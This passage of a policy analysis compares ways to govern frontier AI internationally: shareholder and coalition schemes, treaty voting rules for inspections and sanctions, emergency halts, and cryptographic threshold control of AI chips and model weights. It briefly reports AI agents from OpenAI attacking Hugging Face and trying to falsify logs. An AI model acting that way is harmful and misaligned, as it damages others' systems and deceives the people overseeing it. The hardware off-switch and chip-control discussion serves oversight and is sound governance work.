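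Shareholders' voting power could differ from their financial stake. Bostrom imagines three classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and suggests reserving the classes with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If the company issued a million one-vote shares and a thousand 1,000-vote shares, holders of the 1,000-vote shares would own 0.1 per cent of the company and have half the votes. A 20 per cent limit on share ownership would therefore do little to limit control unless it also applied to votes.

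Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a project owned by the United States, which has 4.2 per cent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1. A national project that Americans owned equally would score about 0.96, while world share ownership, on his rough estimate, scores 0.90 to 0.92. The second is an improvement, but both are extremely unequal, and poor countries would have little influence under either.

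Bostrom's model could start immediately, which is a large practical advantage, because many AI companies already sell shares to the public. But it settles only who owns the developers and leaves limits on training to the host government or a separate treaty. American officials can also restrict foreign investors' voting rights on security grounds, so China might buy a fifth of the company and still have no say in its decisions. Bostrom says he does not hold the proposal with great conviction and developed it so that others could compare it with the alternatives.

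The four arrangements differ most in what happens when the partners object.

| Arrangement | Ordinary decisions | If partners object to a major decision | How others could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 to 1973 | The United States alone | Partners with enough votes can block it | Any member of the UN's telecommunications body, on financial terms |
| Forethought's project | The United States alone | Any four founders can block it, but not under the draft treaty | Countries and large companies buy shares |
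| Belfield's partnership | The United States after consultation | They can only protest or leave | Other allies; rivals get separate agreements |
| Bostrom's company | The company's management and board | They vote their shares, but the host government can still block | Anyone the rules allow buys shares |

### A coalition of middle powers

American allies could improve these terms by organising before they negotiate. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies first form a coalition and then make a deal with Washington, much as the Europeans did over Intelsat. They could refuse to sell chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, or buy large numbers of chips and offer to use them only in a joint project. They could also threaten to supply China. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed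 AGI was close.

The founders' condition in its proposal makes such a coalition especially valuable. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany promised to always vote together, they would have a permanent veto over major decisions. A fifth partner would make the veto safer, because the coalition could then keep it even if one government gave way. The coalition would still have no control over ordinary decisions, so it should use much of its bargaining power to shape the list of major ones.

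If the United States refused, the same countries might build frontier AI without it. Belfield describes a project with chips from the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have been a start. Diverting chips, researchers and electricity to such a project would also slow an American one.

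Belfield considers this a distant second choice for the allies. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence against China, and it is doubtful that Britain or France could replace that protection. The middle powers also have little computing power. According to the figures cited earlier, all countries except the United States and China together have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

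A middle-power coalition looks stronger as a bargaining group than as a rival developer. Its members control supplies that the United States and China both want, and markets that both want to sell to. They could agree on common safety conditions for any model sold to their citizens without needing either country's vote. But these conditions would apply only to models that companies chose to sell there, and would not limit training runs for military use or for a company's own research.

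### Would leaving China out speed up the race?

A coalition led by the United States might frighten China into developing AI faster. Forethought lists racing and conflict among the drawbacks of its own proposal. The proposed project would aim for a monopoly on AGI, much larger training runs than its rivals could manage, and eventually superintelligence. From China's perspective, the members would be asking it to stay below 10²⁷ FLOP while they went far above that limit together.

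Belfield thinks a rival that expected to lose such a race could accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or turn to coercion, from sanctions and espionage to cyberattacks, blockades and threats to bomb data centres. He rejects a joint American and Chinese project as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of theft. But he argues that an allied project would frighten Beijing less than a purely American one, because Washington would find it harder to hide a training run or prepare a surprise attack if several governments and companies had to know about it.

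The argument is fair about secrecy but less convincing about intentions, because allies in Belfield's partnership could not vote down a dangerous plan even if they learned of it. Beijing might also see Britain or Japan as part of the threat.

Supporters of a coalition usually reply that outsiders would benefit too. Forethought's proposal would give countries in good standing access to selected models, trade in AI products and a combined 10 per cent share of the project's profits. The project would also promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Half of the 10 per cent would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03 per cent of the profits from the equal half, and a country with a tenth of their combined population would get another 0.5 per cent. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade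 with the members.

To qualify, a country must not have trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, and this must be verifiable. That limit is roughly 250 times the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A second condition forbids cyberattacks and other aggression against members. The United States has accused China of hacking for years, and members could cite those accusations to exclude China from the start.

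The draft treaty makes a country's standing a major decision but doesn't say whether countries begin in good standing or have to apply for it. The members would need two-thirds of the votes to remove China if every country began in good standing, or to accept it if every country had to apply. China would have good reason to insist that countries begin in good standing, with an independent body to judge the evidence.

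The rewards and penalties may affect China less than almost any other country. American controls already restrict China's access to chips, so the members would have less left to withhold. China has also ordered few of the H200s that the United States now allows it to buy, which suggests that chips alone would not persuade it to stop training large models. A promise about its sovereignty would be more valuable to China, but the promise would come from the countries it feared and would be hardest to enforce once those countries had the most powerful AI.

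Letting other countries join later is a stronger reply, as long as joining gives them influence. Forethought's proposal invites China as a non-founding member, and excluding a willing applicant would be a major decision, so four founders could veto China's exclusion. Once inside, though, China could buy at most 23 per cent of the votes. Even if every country sharing the reserved 10 per cent voted with China, they would have only 33 per cent. The nine founders would have the other 67 per cent, just enough for a major decision, so newcomers could never block the founders if the founders voted together.

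China seems to have little reason to pay for a quarter of a project on those terms, unless it expects the founders to quarrel. The founders could offer it one of the seats that count towards the two-thirds condition. It would then be one of ten founders, seven of whom would have to agree, so it would need three partners to block a decision. That is still much weaker than the veto it would have in a council of two. Bostrom likewise concedes that shares in an American company would not make rivals abandon their own projects at present, although they might reduce the urgency. He thinks a rival might step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing risked a catastrophe.

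Two coalitions might also form separately and merge later. China already has a possible starting point for one in the World AI Cooperation Organization. Each coalition could first settle its members' differences, leaving fewer parties at the final negotiation. The merged body would probably need a majority in each of the old coalitions to make decisions. If each had one dominant power, the body would work much like a council of two.

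A merger would be easier if the two sides had kept compatible rules from the beginning. They could, for example, measure training compute in the same way and keep records that the other side's inspectors could later check. Belfield suggests a modest version, in which the allied project shares edited risk assessments and test results with its rivals. But years of separate development could also give each side secrets it did not want to reveal, and a coalition that was winning would have little reason to merge. The reply therefore works best if the coalition commits to merger terms before it knows who is ahead.

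### The first two tests inside and outside the coalition

Suppose the hypothetical Blocs A and C form a coalition modeled on Forethought's project. A has a majority of the votes, but major decisions also need C's consent. Bloc B stays outside.

If the training compute limit is an ordinary matter, A rejects C's proposed cut without needing anyone else's support, and A's laboratory carries out its planned run. Classing the limit as a major decision would let C stop A from raising it, but C still could not lower it without A's consent.

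Under majority rule, B and C would have outvoted A, so C lost its only ally on this question by leaving B out. C could instead form a separate coalition with B, in which both cap their own training at 10²⁶ FLOP. A's run would still go ahead on the chips it already has. But A will need C's machines for its next generation of chips, and B and C could refuse to deliver them until A accepts the limit. They would have to hold out long enough for the shortage to hurt A, while A tried to win C back with cheaper access to its models.

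In the second test, if B is outside the coalition, it has never promised to admit the inspectors that A and C want to send to its data centre. A and C can agree at once to withdraw B's good standing, and B has no vote to block this, but they can only restrict what they sell to B and share with it. B will open the site if it values that trade more than the secrecy of its military work. B is building its own chips, so the threat of losing trade will probably weaken each year.

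If B has joined, A and C can outvote it and order the inspection under rules that B accepted. B could still lock the inspectors out, but it would lose its shares, its access to chips and its reputation for keeping agreements. Membership gives A and C more to take away from B, so it helps most if B has had time to rely on the benefits.

If the suspected site were in Bloc A, however, A could block enforcement by the same coalition, because enforcement is a major decision and A has enough votes to stop it. C could complain, refuse to deliver machines or leave, but B would have no standing to ask for an inspection.

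## Inspections, sanctions and emergency halts

In the coalition of Blocs A and C, A could block enforcement against itself because no measure could pass without its votes. Founders could instead let a measure go ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. The Seabed Authority already has a rule like this for mining plans.

Whether members must vote to approve an action or to stop it can matter more than the size of the majority required. In a council of N members, an action that requires m votes to approve needs m supporters. If it instead takes m votes to stop the action, it goes ahead as long as N − m + 1 members don't vote against it. With 15 members, raising the majority for approval from more than half to three-quarters raises the number of supporters needed from 8 to 12. If three-quarters must instead vote to stop the action, only 4 members are needed for it to go ahead, and they can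 abstain or miss the meeting.

### Two ways to open a suspected site

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the Executive Council 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision. If both have seats, the inspection goes ahead when at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it. The Council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and its discussions must not delay the inspectors.

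Under the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, by contrast, the initial default is no inspection, because approving one takes 30 votes in a council of 51. The default then changes from stage to stage (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996).

| Stage | Time to decide | What happens without enough votes | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an inspection | 96 hours | No inspection | 30 to start it |
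| Continuing after the inspectors' first report | 72 hours | The inspection continues | 26 to stop it |
| Drilling for evidence | 72 hours | No drilling | 26 to allow it |
| Extending the inspection beyond 60 days | 72 hours | The inspection ends | 26 to extend it |
| Ending early, if the inspectors recommend it | 72 hours | The inspection ends | 34 to keep it going |

Here too, the accuser and the accused may speak but not vote. Opponents have their best chance of blocking an inspection at the beginning, because once the inspectors are at work, in most cases the council has to gather votes to overrule them. The inspectors do need new approval to use more intrusive methods or stay much longer.

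The threshold of 30 votes was a compromise that the United States and China reached in the last weeks of the talks. An earlier draft required a simple majority, or 26 votes, while China wanted two-thirds, or 34.

In the invented council of 15, Blocs A, B and C each have four partner states. Stopping an inspection under the chemical weapons rule would take 12 votes, and starting one under the test-ban rule would take nine, at the same proportion as 30 of 51. The results below assume that each group votes as one.

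| Groups in favour of the inspection | Chemical weapons rule | Test-ban rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stopped | Does not start |
| One | Goes ahead | Does not start |
| Two | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Three | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Under the chemical weapons rule, no two groups could together stop an inspection, while under the test-ban rule, any two could launch one. The rules give different results only when a single group wants the inspection, which would then go ahead under the chemical weapons rule but not under the test-ban rule. The same situation may arise in a dispute between two rivals if the third group stays out. If each of the 15 members voted by tossing a coin, the inspection would go ahead about 98 per cent of the time under the chemical weapons rule and about 30 per cent under the test-ban rule.

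### An inspection power that nobody has used

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The test-ban treaty is not in force, so nobody has used its inspection procedure either.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had occasions to use its challenge inspection procedure. The United States has accused several members of breaking the Convention. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the Convention's inspectors only to identify the substance. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the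 targets.

Governments rarely explain why they did not request an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. A government that requests one has to give the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its spies or satellites. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence, even if it moved the evidence in time. It may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's sites. Quiet consultations or a fact-finding mission carry less risk, and the Convention's inspectors already make routine visits to declared sites.

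The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some violations, but there is no good way to measure that. Some officials and analysts warned early on that the power would lose credibility if nobody used it.

This record suggests that an easy voting rule would not be enough for an AI regime if one government still had to make the accusation. The regime's experts could instead trigger an inspection whenever a site's electricity use passed a published level. Inspectors could also visit some large data centres at random, so that a visit would not imply guilt. Either method would spare governments from revealing intelligence but would miss sites that nobody had declared or detected.

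### Trade rulings and the empty appeals court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed the default for adopting rulings in trade disputes, and the new rule worked for two decades before it failed. Before 1995, a panel's ruling took effect only if every government accepted it, including the loser. Under the WTO, members adopt a ruling unless all of them agree to reject it, and the same rule covers permission to retaliate if the loser does not comply. Adoption became practically automatic because the winner would have to agree to reject a ruling in its favor.

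But the members still needed ordinary consensus to appoint judges to the appeals body. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and missing deadlines. It blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016 and has blocked every appointment since 2017. The body has seven seats and needs three judges for each appeal. In December 2019 only one judge was left, and her term ended in November 2020.

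A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing to a court that has no judges. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States has not joined them.

The American complaints may have had merit, and many members shared some of them. But the United States could disable the whole system without winning a vote on any ruling, because appointing judges still required its consent. The founders of an AI regime could prevent this by letting inspectors and judges stay in office until the members appoint successors, or by letting a neutral official fill a vacancy from an agreed list after 90 days. A bloc that distrusted the judges would then need another way to correct them, such as overturning a ruling by a large majority.

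### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council tried a reversed default on a much harder question, Iran's nuclear programme. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but they knew Russia or China could veto new ones.

Under Resolution 2231, if a participant in the Iran nuclear deal complained of a serious breach, the UN Security Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. Otherwise, the old sanctions would return. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution to continue the relief, and the other permanent members could not use their vetoes to prevent this.

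The Council adopted this arrangement unanimously. The Russian ambassador praised its "reliable filters" for settling disagreements, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members, including Britain and France, replied that it was no longer a participant and had no right to complain. The sanctions did not return in practice.

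Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day process on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the relief. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had held a veto.

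Russia and China then proposed extending the deal's timetable by six months, but the proposal failed on 26 September by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions were due to return the next day, but the Russian delegate said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

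Moscow argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had no grounds for using the procedure, and that the relief would therefore become permanent when the resolution expired in October. Britain had answered before the vote that a participant only needed to notify the Council of what it believed was a serious breach. Britain's reading fits the procedure's purpose, because requiring everyone's agreement to trigger it would have restored the veto. In June 2026 China still objected that the Council "has never reached a consensus" on using it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

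UN staff treat the sanctions as back in force and have restored the official list of targets. But the committee that oversees the sanctions cannot do its work, because many related decisions still need Russian and Chinese consent. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) gives three examples. The committee agrees its reports by consensus, so Russia and China could block one that the United States had drafted. In March they blocked the Council's monthly programme because it included a briefing on the sanctions. In April they apparently opposed an American request to update the list of targets.

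The Council still held the briefing because no member can veto a procedural vote. Eleven members approved the agenda, Russia and China opposed it, and two members abstained. In June, after another vote with the same result, Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions for the time being. The committee still had no chair by mid-September, according to The National, and the double veto that month ended the attempt to revive its expert panel.

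The reversed default gave Britain and its partners a legal result they could not have won in an ordinary vote. Governments that accept the result have a duty to enforce the sanctions. Russia and China do not accept it, and they are among the countries whose trade with Iran matters most. In an AI regime, a similar clause could end chip sales to a bloc that broke the compute limit unless the members voted to continue the sales. How well it worked would depend on whether the blocs that made the chips supported it, especially the accused bloc's main supplier.

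The treaty could at least prevent a long argument about whether the procedure had begun by naming an official who must confirm within two days that a complaint comes from a member and meets the formal conditions. It should also set out what happens by default if reports, appointments or lists are blocked, since a losing bloc will probably try to block these next.

### When hours matter

Thirty days is far too long to wait when an AI system is breaking into computers. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of how much time there is to respond. The dates below come from later accounts by Hugging Face and OpenAI.

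| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents begin their attack | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | 46 |

Under the test-ban treaty's 96-hour limit, a council could have started debating in the first minute of the attack and still voted after it was over. The chemical weapons rule's 12-hour limit would have been fast enough, but the council would not have known which company to order to stop. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion by 16 July at the latest, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Requiring laboratories to check their own logs within hours of a warning, to find the source sooner,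 might have saved more time than any change in the decision rule.

Some halts don't need a joint decision. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second crash of that model in five months. The next day, China's regulator ordered its airlines to stop flying the model, and the EU followed on 12 March. The American regulator said on 12 March that it saw no basis for a halt, then ordered one the next day after reviewing new evidence. Each government acted in its own airspace. The fault in the aircraft was real, though China's trade dispute with the United States made it easy to suspect a political motive.

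Blocs could likewise shut down any copy of a dangerous AI system running in their own data centres, but they would need the regime to shut down copies elsewhere. Waiting for a council to vote is most dangerous at the start of an emergency, so an official on duty around the clock could have the power to give a first order without a vote. The MIRI draft gives the head of its technical body a similar temporary power over compute limits.

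The power to order an emergency halt would be safer if each order lapsed quickly and became harder to renew after the first renewal. South Africa's constitution does this for states of emergency. A declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, later ones need 60 per cent of the members, and none may last more than three months.

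An AI regime would need much shorter periods. For example, the duty officer's order might last 24 hours. The council could extend it to a week with eight of 15 votes, and then week by week with ten. If the council could not agree, the system would restart. That default protects the owner from a halt that is forgotten or politically motivated, but it also gives the owner a reason to stall. A fairer version might let the halt continue for up to 72 hours while independent engineers tested the system, unless a majority voted to end it.

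### False alarms

The evidence needed for a halt should depend on how long the halt lasts. If p is the probability that the danger is real, a halt is worth ordering when

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a needless halt

Suppose a needless halt does one unit of harm an hour and a timely halt prevents 100 units. A one-hour halt then reduces expected harm only if the probability of danger is above about 1%.

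| Length of halt | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6% |
| 24 hours | 19% |
| 72 hours | 42% |
| 30 days | 88% |

A duty officer could therefore reasonably order a short halt on evidence that would not justify a long one. The calculation assumes that the halt works and that the harm it causes grows in proportion to its length. The harm would grow faster if, for example, a hospital could manage without a system for an hour but not for a day.

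Most alarms would probably be false because real emergencies are rare. Suppose the regime receives 200 alarming reports a year and four are real. Its test confirms 95 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. It would confirm about 3.8 real emergencies and 9.8 false ones, so only 28 per cent of the confirmed reports would be real. On the figures above, that is enough to justify a 24-hour halt but not a 72-hour one.

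If a second, equally accurate test also had to confirm the report, false alarms would fall to about one every two years, and 88 per cent of confirmed reports would be real. But the regime would miss about one real emergency in 10 instead of one in 20. A sensible procedure would use the first test to decide whether to order the short halt and the second to decide whether to extend it.

The second test helps this much only if it is independent. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify logs, and two teams reading the same false log could make the same mistake. The regime could require matching records from networks in two blocs, but then an intrusion that had reached only one bloc would fail the test.

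### Halts as a weapon

A bloc might also raise an alarm dishonestly. B could report A's new model as dangerous on the day of its release, when a halt would drive customers to B's companies. It could then file another report every week. Halting a training run would usually do less commercial damage, since the developer could save its progress and resume later, but the damage from repeated halts would add up.

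The test-ban treaty allows its council to punish a state for a frivolous or abusive inspection request by making it pay for the preparations, or by temporarily suspending its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its council only to consider whether a state that makes an abusive request should pay some of the costs. An AI regime could adopt the test-ban treaty's stronger penalties and also limit the total time each year that a system may spend under emergency orders without a council vote.

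If a bloc had to pay whenever an alarm it raised turned out to be false, however, it might keep quiet about a real one. Governments already seem too reluctant to request chemical weapons inspections. The regime should therefore punish only dishonest reports, with independent experts judging which reports were dishonest and which were honest mistakes. After an honest mistake, the regime could compensate hospitals and companies from a common fund so that the accuser would not have to pay.

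The duty officer would need some protection too. If the blocs appointed that person by consensus, any of them could leave the post empty, as the United States did with the WTO's judges, so a deputy should take over automatically. A would still worry about giving anyone this power, because it has the most systems that an order could stop. It might accept an officer who could cut a system's outside connections but not demand its code or parameters.

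### The inspection and emergency tests

In the second test, Blocs A and C want inspectors inside a data centre in Bloc B within two weeks. Copying the two treaty rules would not work in a council of only three blocs. If A filed the request, neither A nor B could vote, so C would have the only vote. The council could then never stop an inspection under the chemical weapons rule, which would take all three votes, or start one under the test-ban rule, which would take two. Founders who bar the parties from voting need a larger council or a threshold based on the members who can still vote.

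Thirteen of the council's 15 members could vote. Under the test-ban rule, A's four partners and C's group have exactly the nine votes needed to approve the inspection. B's partners could defeat the request by persuading one of those nine to abstain. Under the chemical weapons rule, B would need 12 votes to stop the inspection. Its partners and all of C's group would provide only nine, so it would also need three of A's partners.

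Both procedures would fit into two weeks, since the test-ban treaty requires inspectors to reach the country within six days of the request. B could still refuse to let them in, but it would have a weaker excuse if the regime copied another feature of the two treaties, which let a state protect secrets unrelated to the inspection as long as it tries to show its compliance in another way. B might cover its military equipment but let inspectors count the chips and compare the site's computing records with its electricity use. If B refused even that, chip sales to it could stop after a fixed period unless the council voted to continue them.

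In the third test, a system from Bloc A's laboratory is breaking into networks in all three blocs. Blocs B and C want it stopped within six hours, but A's delegate has no instructions yet.

| Decision rule | Would the regime order the halt in time? |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | No, unless A's instructions arrive and tell its delegate to agree |
| Consensus | Only if A's delegate raises no objection |
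| Two of the three blocs | Yes, if B and C can vote quickly |
| A majority in each of three groups | Only if three of A's four partners vote for it |
| A coalition led by A, with B outside | Only if A agrees |
| A 24-hour order from a duty officer | Yes, if the evidence meets the agreed standard |

The duty officer has intrusion records from three blocs, better evidence than most alarms would provide. A's engineers suspect that the reports are mistaken, and a 24-hour order would give them time to prove it. The officer could first cut the system's outside connections, except those to hospitals that depend on it, provided the engineers could separate that traffic safely.

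If the engineers failed to settle the matter within a day, the groups led by B and C could use their ten votes in the council to pass every extension in the example, even if A's whole group objected. Before joining, A would probably insist that longer extensions need 11 votes, so that at least one of its partners would have to agree. This would give A reasonable protection against a commercial attack without letting it block the first week.

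B and C could shut down the copies on their own territory while the officer was still reading the records. They would depend on the laboratory to obey the order for the copies in Bloc A, unless its chips needed a permission that would expire if not regularly renewed.

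## Sharing technical control of chips and models

If A's chips needed a permission that regularly expired, Blocs B and C could stop A's system by not renewing that permission, without the laboratory's help. Chips could enforce other decisions in the same way. They would run only under rules that enough blocs had approved, so an outvoted bloc could not keep the old rules by ignoring the vote.

### Keys and thresholds

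A cryptographic key is a long secret number that its holder uses to sign digital messages. Anyone can check a signature against a matching public number, but nobody without the key can realistically forge one. A chip that carries the public numbers of Blocs A, B and C can therefore count how many of them have signed an instruction. Under k-of-n control, the system acts only if at least k of the n key holders sign the instruction. Any n − k + 1 holders can block it by refusing to sign, because fewer than k holders then remain.

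| Keys needed | Who can act | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Any bloc alone | Only all three together |
| Two of three | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| Three of three | Only all three together | Any bloc alone |

If any two of the three keys are enough, B and C can act against A, much as they could by majority vote, but without needing A to carry out the decision. If all three keys are required, each bloc has a veto, and one lost or withheld key stops everything.

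In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its own election because one of three trustees had lost his key, and without it nobody could read the result. The association decided to repeat the vote with a rule that any two of the three keys are enough, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). It had originally required all three so that no two trustees could collude, and the new rule gives up that protection.

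If each of three holders independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing a key, a system that needs all three keys fails about 14 per cent of the time, and one that needs any two fails about 0.7 per cent of the time. However, the two-key system is more vulnerable to theft. If a thief has an independent 5 per cent chance of stealing each key, the thief gets enough keys about 0.7 per cent of the time when two are needed and about 0.01 per cent when all three are. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. These would help with accidents but not with a government that deliberately withholds its signature.

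The members can also divide a single secret so that any two of them can rebuild it. Suppose the secret is 7. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x and tells A that it passes through 10 at x = 1, B that it passes through 13 at x = 2, and C that it passes through 16 at x = 3. Any two members can use their points to work out the line and find its value at x = 0, which is the secret. One point isn't enough, because a line through it could have any value at x = 0. To require k members instead of two, the line is replaced with a curve that takes k points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, so that fewer than k points reveal nothing about the secret.

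### Signed rules on AI chips

The most developed proposal for putting such a rule into AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor. It could add up the computation that many chips use for one model and sign a statement that the total was below a limit, without revealing the exact figure. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

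The processor could go further and stop any training run that broke a set of rules. In Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the simplest arrangement for an international agreement has three parts:

- Every "approver" must sign a change to the rules. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could share one approver's place.
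- Each set of rules expires, for example after three months. A chip locks if its owner has not installed the next set by then.
- A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current rules if the full group cannot agree on new ones.

Expiry is meant to make owners install the changes. Without it, a government could approve a stricter rule, wait for the others to install it, and leave the old rule on its own chips.

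It also makes an off-switch more dependable. Nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection, so Petrie proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving. Thousands of small circuits in each chip would each generate a random number. Whoever controlled the keys would sign a licence for that number, and the licence would add to the circuit's allowance of computation. When the allowance ran out, the circuit would stop doing its part of the chip's work. Because each licence fits only one random number, the chip's owner could not use it twice. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100.

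*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting a central authority, such as a regulator or treaty body, issue licences of this kind. Dividing the keys would avoid giving one body that much power. In one version Belfield describes, the chips for a frontier training run would start only after every party had approved the work cryptographically.

Even so, a vote would take effect only when existing permissions expired. Suppose B and C use two of the three keys to cut the compute limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP the day after A's chips received a 90-day permission. A's planned run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 72 days on 200,000 H200 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed, so A could finish it under the old rule. With 100,000 chips it would take 145 days, and the new rule would stop it partway. Shorter permissions would reduce this delay but make every missed renewal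 more damaging.

### From blocking rules to stopping development

A veto over new rules normally leaves the old ones in force. But if the old rules expire and every approver must sign their replacement, one missing signature leaves the chips without valid rules, and they lock. A bloc with approval power could demand concessions on trade or technology as the expiry date approached. Aarne and Petrie see a greater danger if an approver has secretly freed its own chips from the system, since it could then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

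How much power each bloc has depends on two thresholds, one for new rules and one for extending the current ones.

| Signatures for new rules | Signatures for an extension | What one bloc can do alone | What two blocs can do together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Three | Block new rules and let all chips lock | Nothing more |
| Three | Two | Block new rules | Keep the old rules, or let all chips lock |
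| Three | One | Block new rules and keep the old ones | Nothing more |
| Two | Two | Nothing | Change the rules, keep the old ones, or let all chips lock |

If one bloc could extend the old rules alone, it could sign a stricter rule in public, then secretly extend the old one for a hidden data centre. Requiring two signatures makes that harder, although two blocs could still threaten to let the rules expire unless the third gave way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the signing devices could number each approval and be unable to issue conflicting ones, but leave the details to further research.

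They also consider accepting that any of the main parties could stop frontier AI development by withdrawing its consent. They write that this could be justified if the technology could endanger people everywhere. Some of those parties might use the threat of a stoppage to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

The case for this veto is strongest when a pause hurts all the blocs about equally. A bloc that is far behind loses less from a pause than the leader does, so it can threaten one more convincingly, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety. A stoppage would also be intolerable if it shut down hospitals. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the veto would work best if it covered only chips for AI research, while chips that run existing services fell back on separate rules.

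This fallback, the baseline ruleset, would be stricter than the normal rules but would not lock the chip. Small groups of chips could still run any computation, and larger groups might keep running models that the approvers had already accepted as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take these uses away. It could also make majority control easier to accept, since an outvoted state could let its rules expire and fall back on the baseline. But they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and they expect the baseline to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

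For training, the default is close to a full halt. On the policy scale from earlier, this favours Bloc C, because the blocs could then agree unanimously only on very strict policies. Extensions would remove most of C's advantage. If policy 3 were in force and two signatures could extend it, A and B would both sign, because each prefers 3 to a halt. C would be stuck with 3, as it would be without any expiry.

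A major state that isn't one of the approvers would want enough votes to block changes on its own. Otherwise, as Aarne and Petrie warn, the other states could write a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by that state.

An emergency halt needs much shorter permissions. To stop A's system within six hours, B and C would need permissions that lasted no more than six hours. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop legitimate users. The founders might require short permissions only at the largest data centres, which can afford several separate connections. If renewal required two signatures, A would need one partner's signature to keep its system running, which reverses the usual default. People would still have to decide whether to renew because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, a device can detect that a model is searching for security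 flaws, but not whether someone means to repair or exploit them.

### Dividing a model among nine governments

Forethought wants to use shared control to guard against a different danger, a US takeover of the joint project once the project has built AGI. The project would encrypt the finished model's parameters, or weights, and give each of the nine founders a part, "if technically feasible". Six founders would have to agree to unlock the weights, so any four could keep the model locked.

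Control of the keys would not quite match voting power. The United States could block any major decision by vote, yet six of its eight allies could unlock the weights without it. The project could fix this by dividing the secret into 12 parts, with four for the United States and one for each ally, and requiring nine to unlock the model. The allies would have only eight parts between them, so they could not unlock it without the United States. The United States would need five allies to unlock it, and any four allies could still prevent the model from being unlocked.

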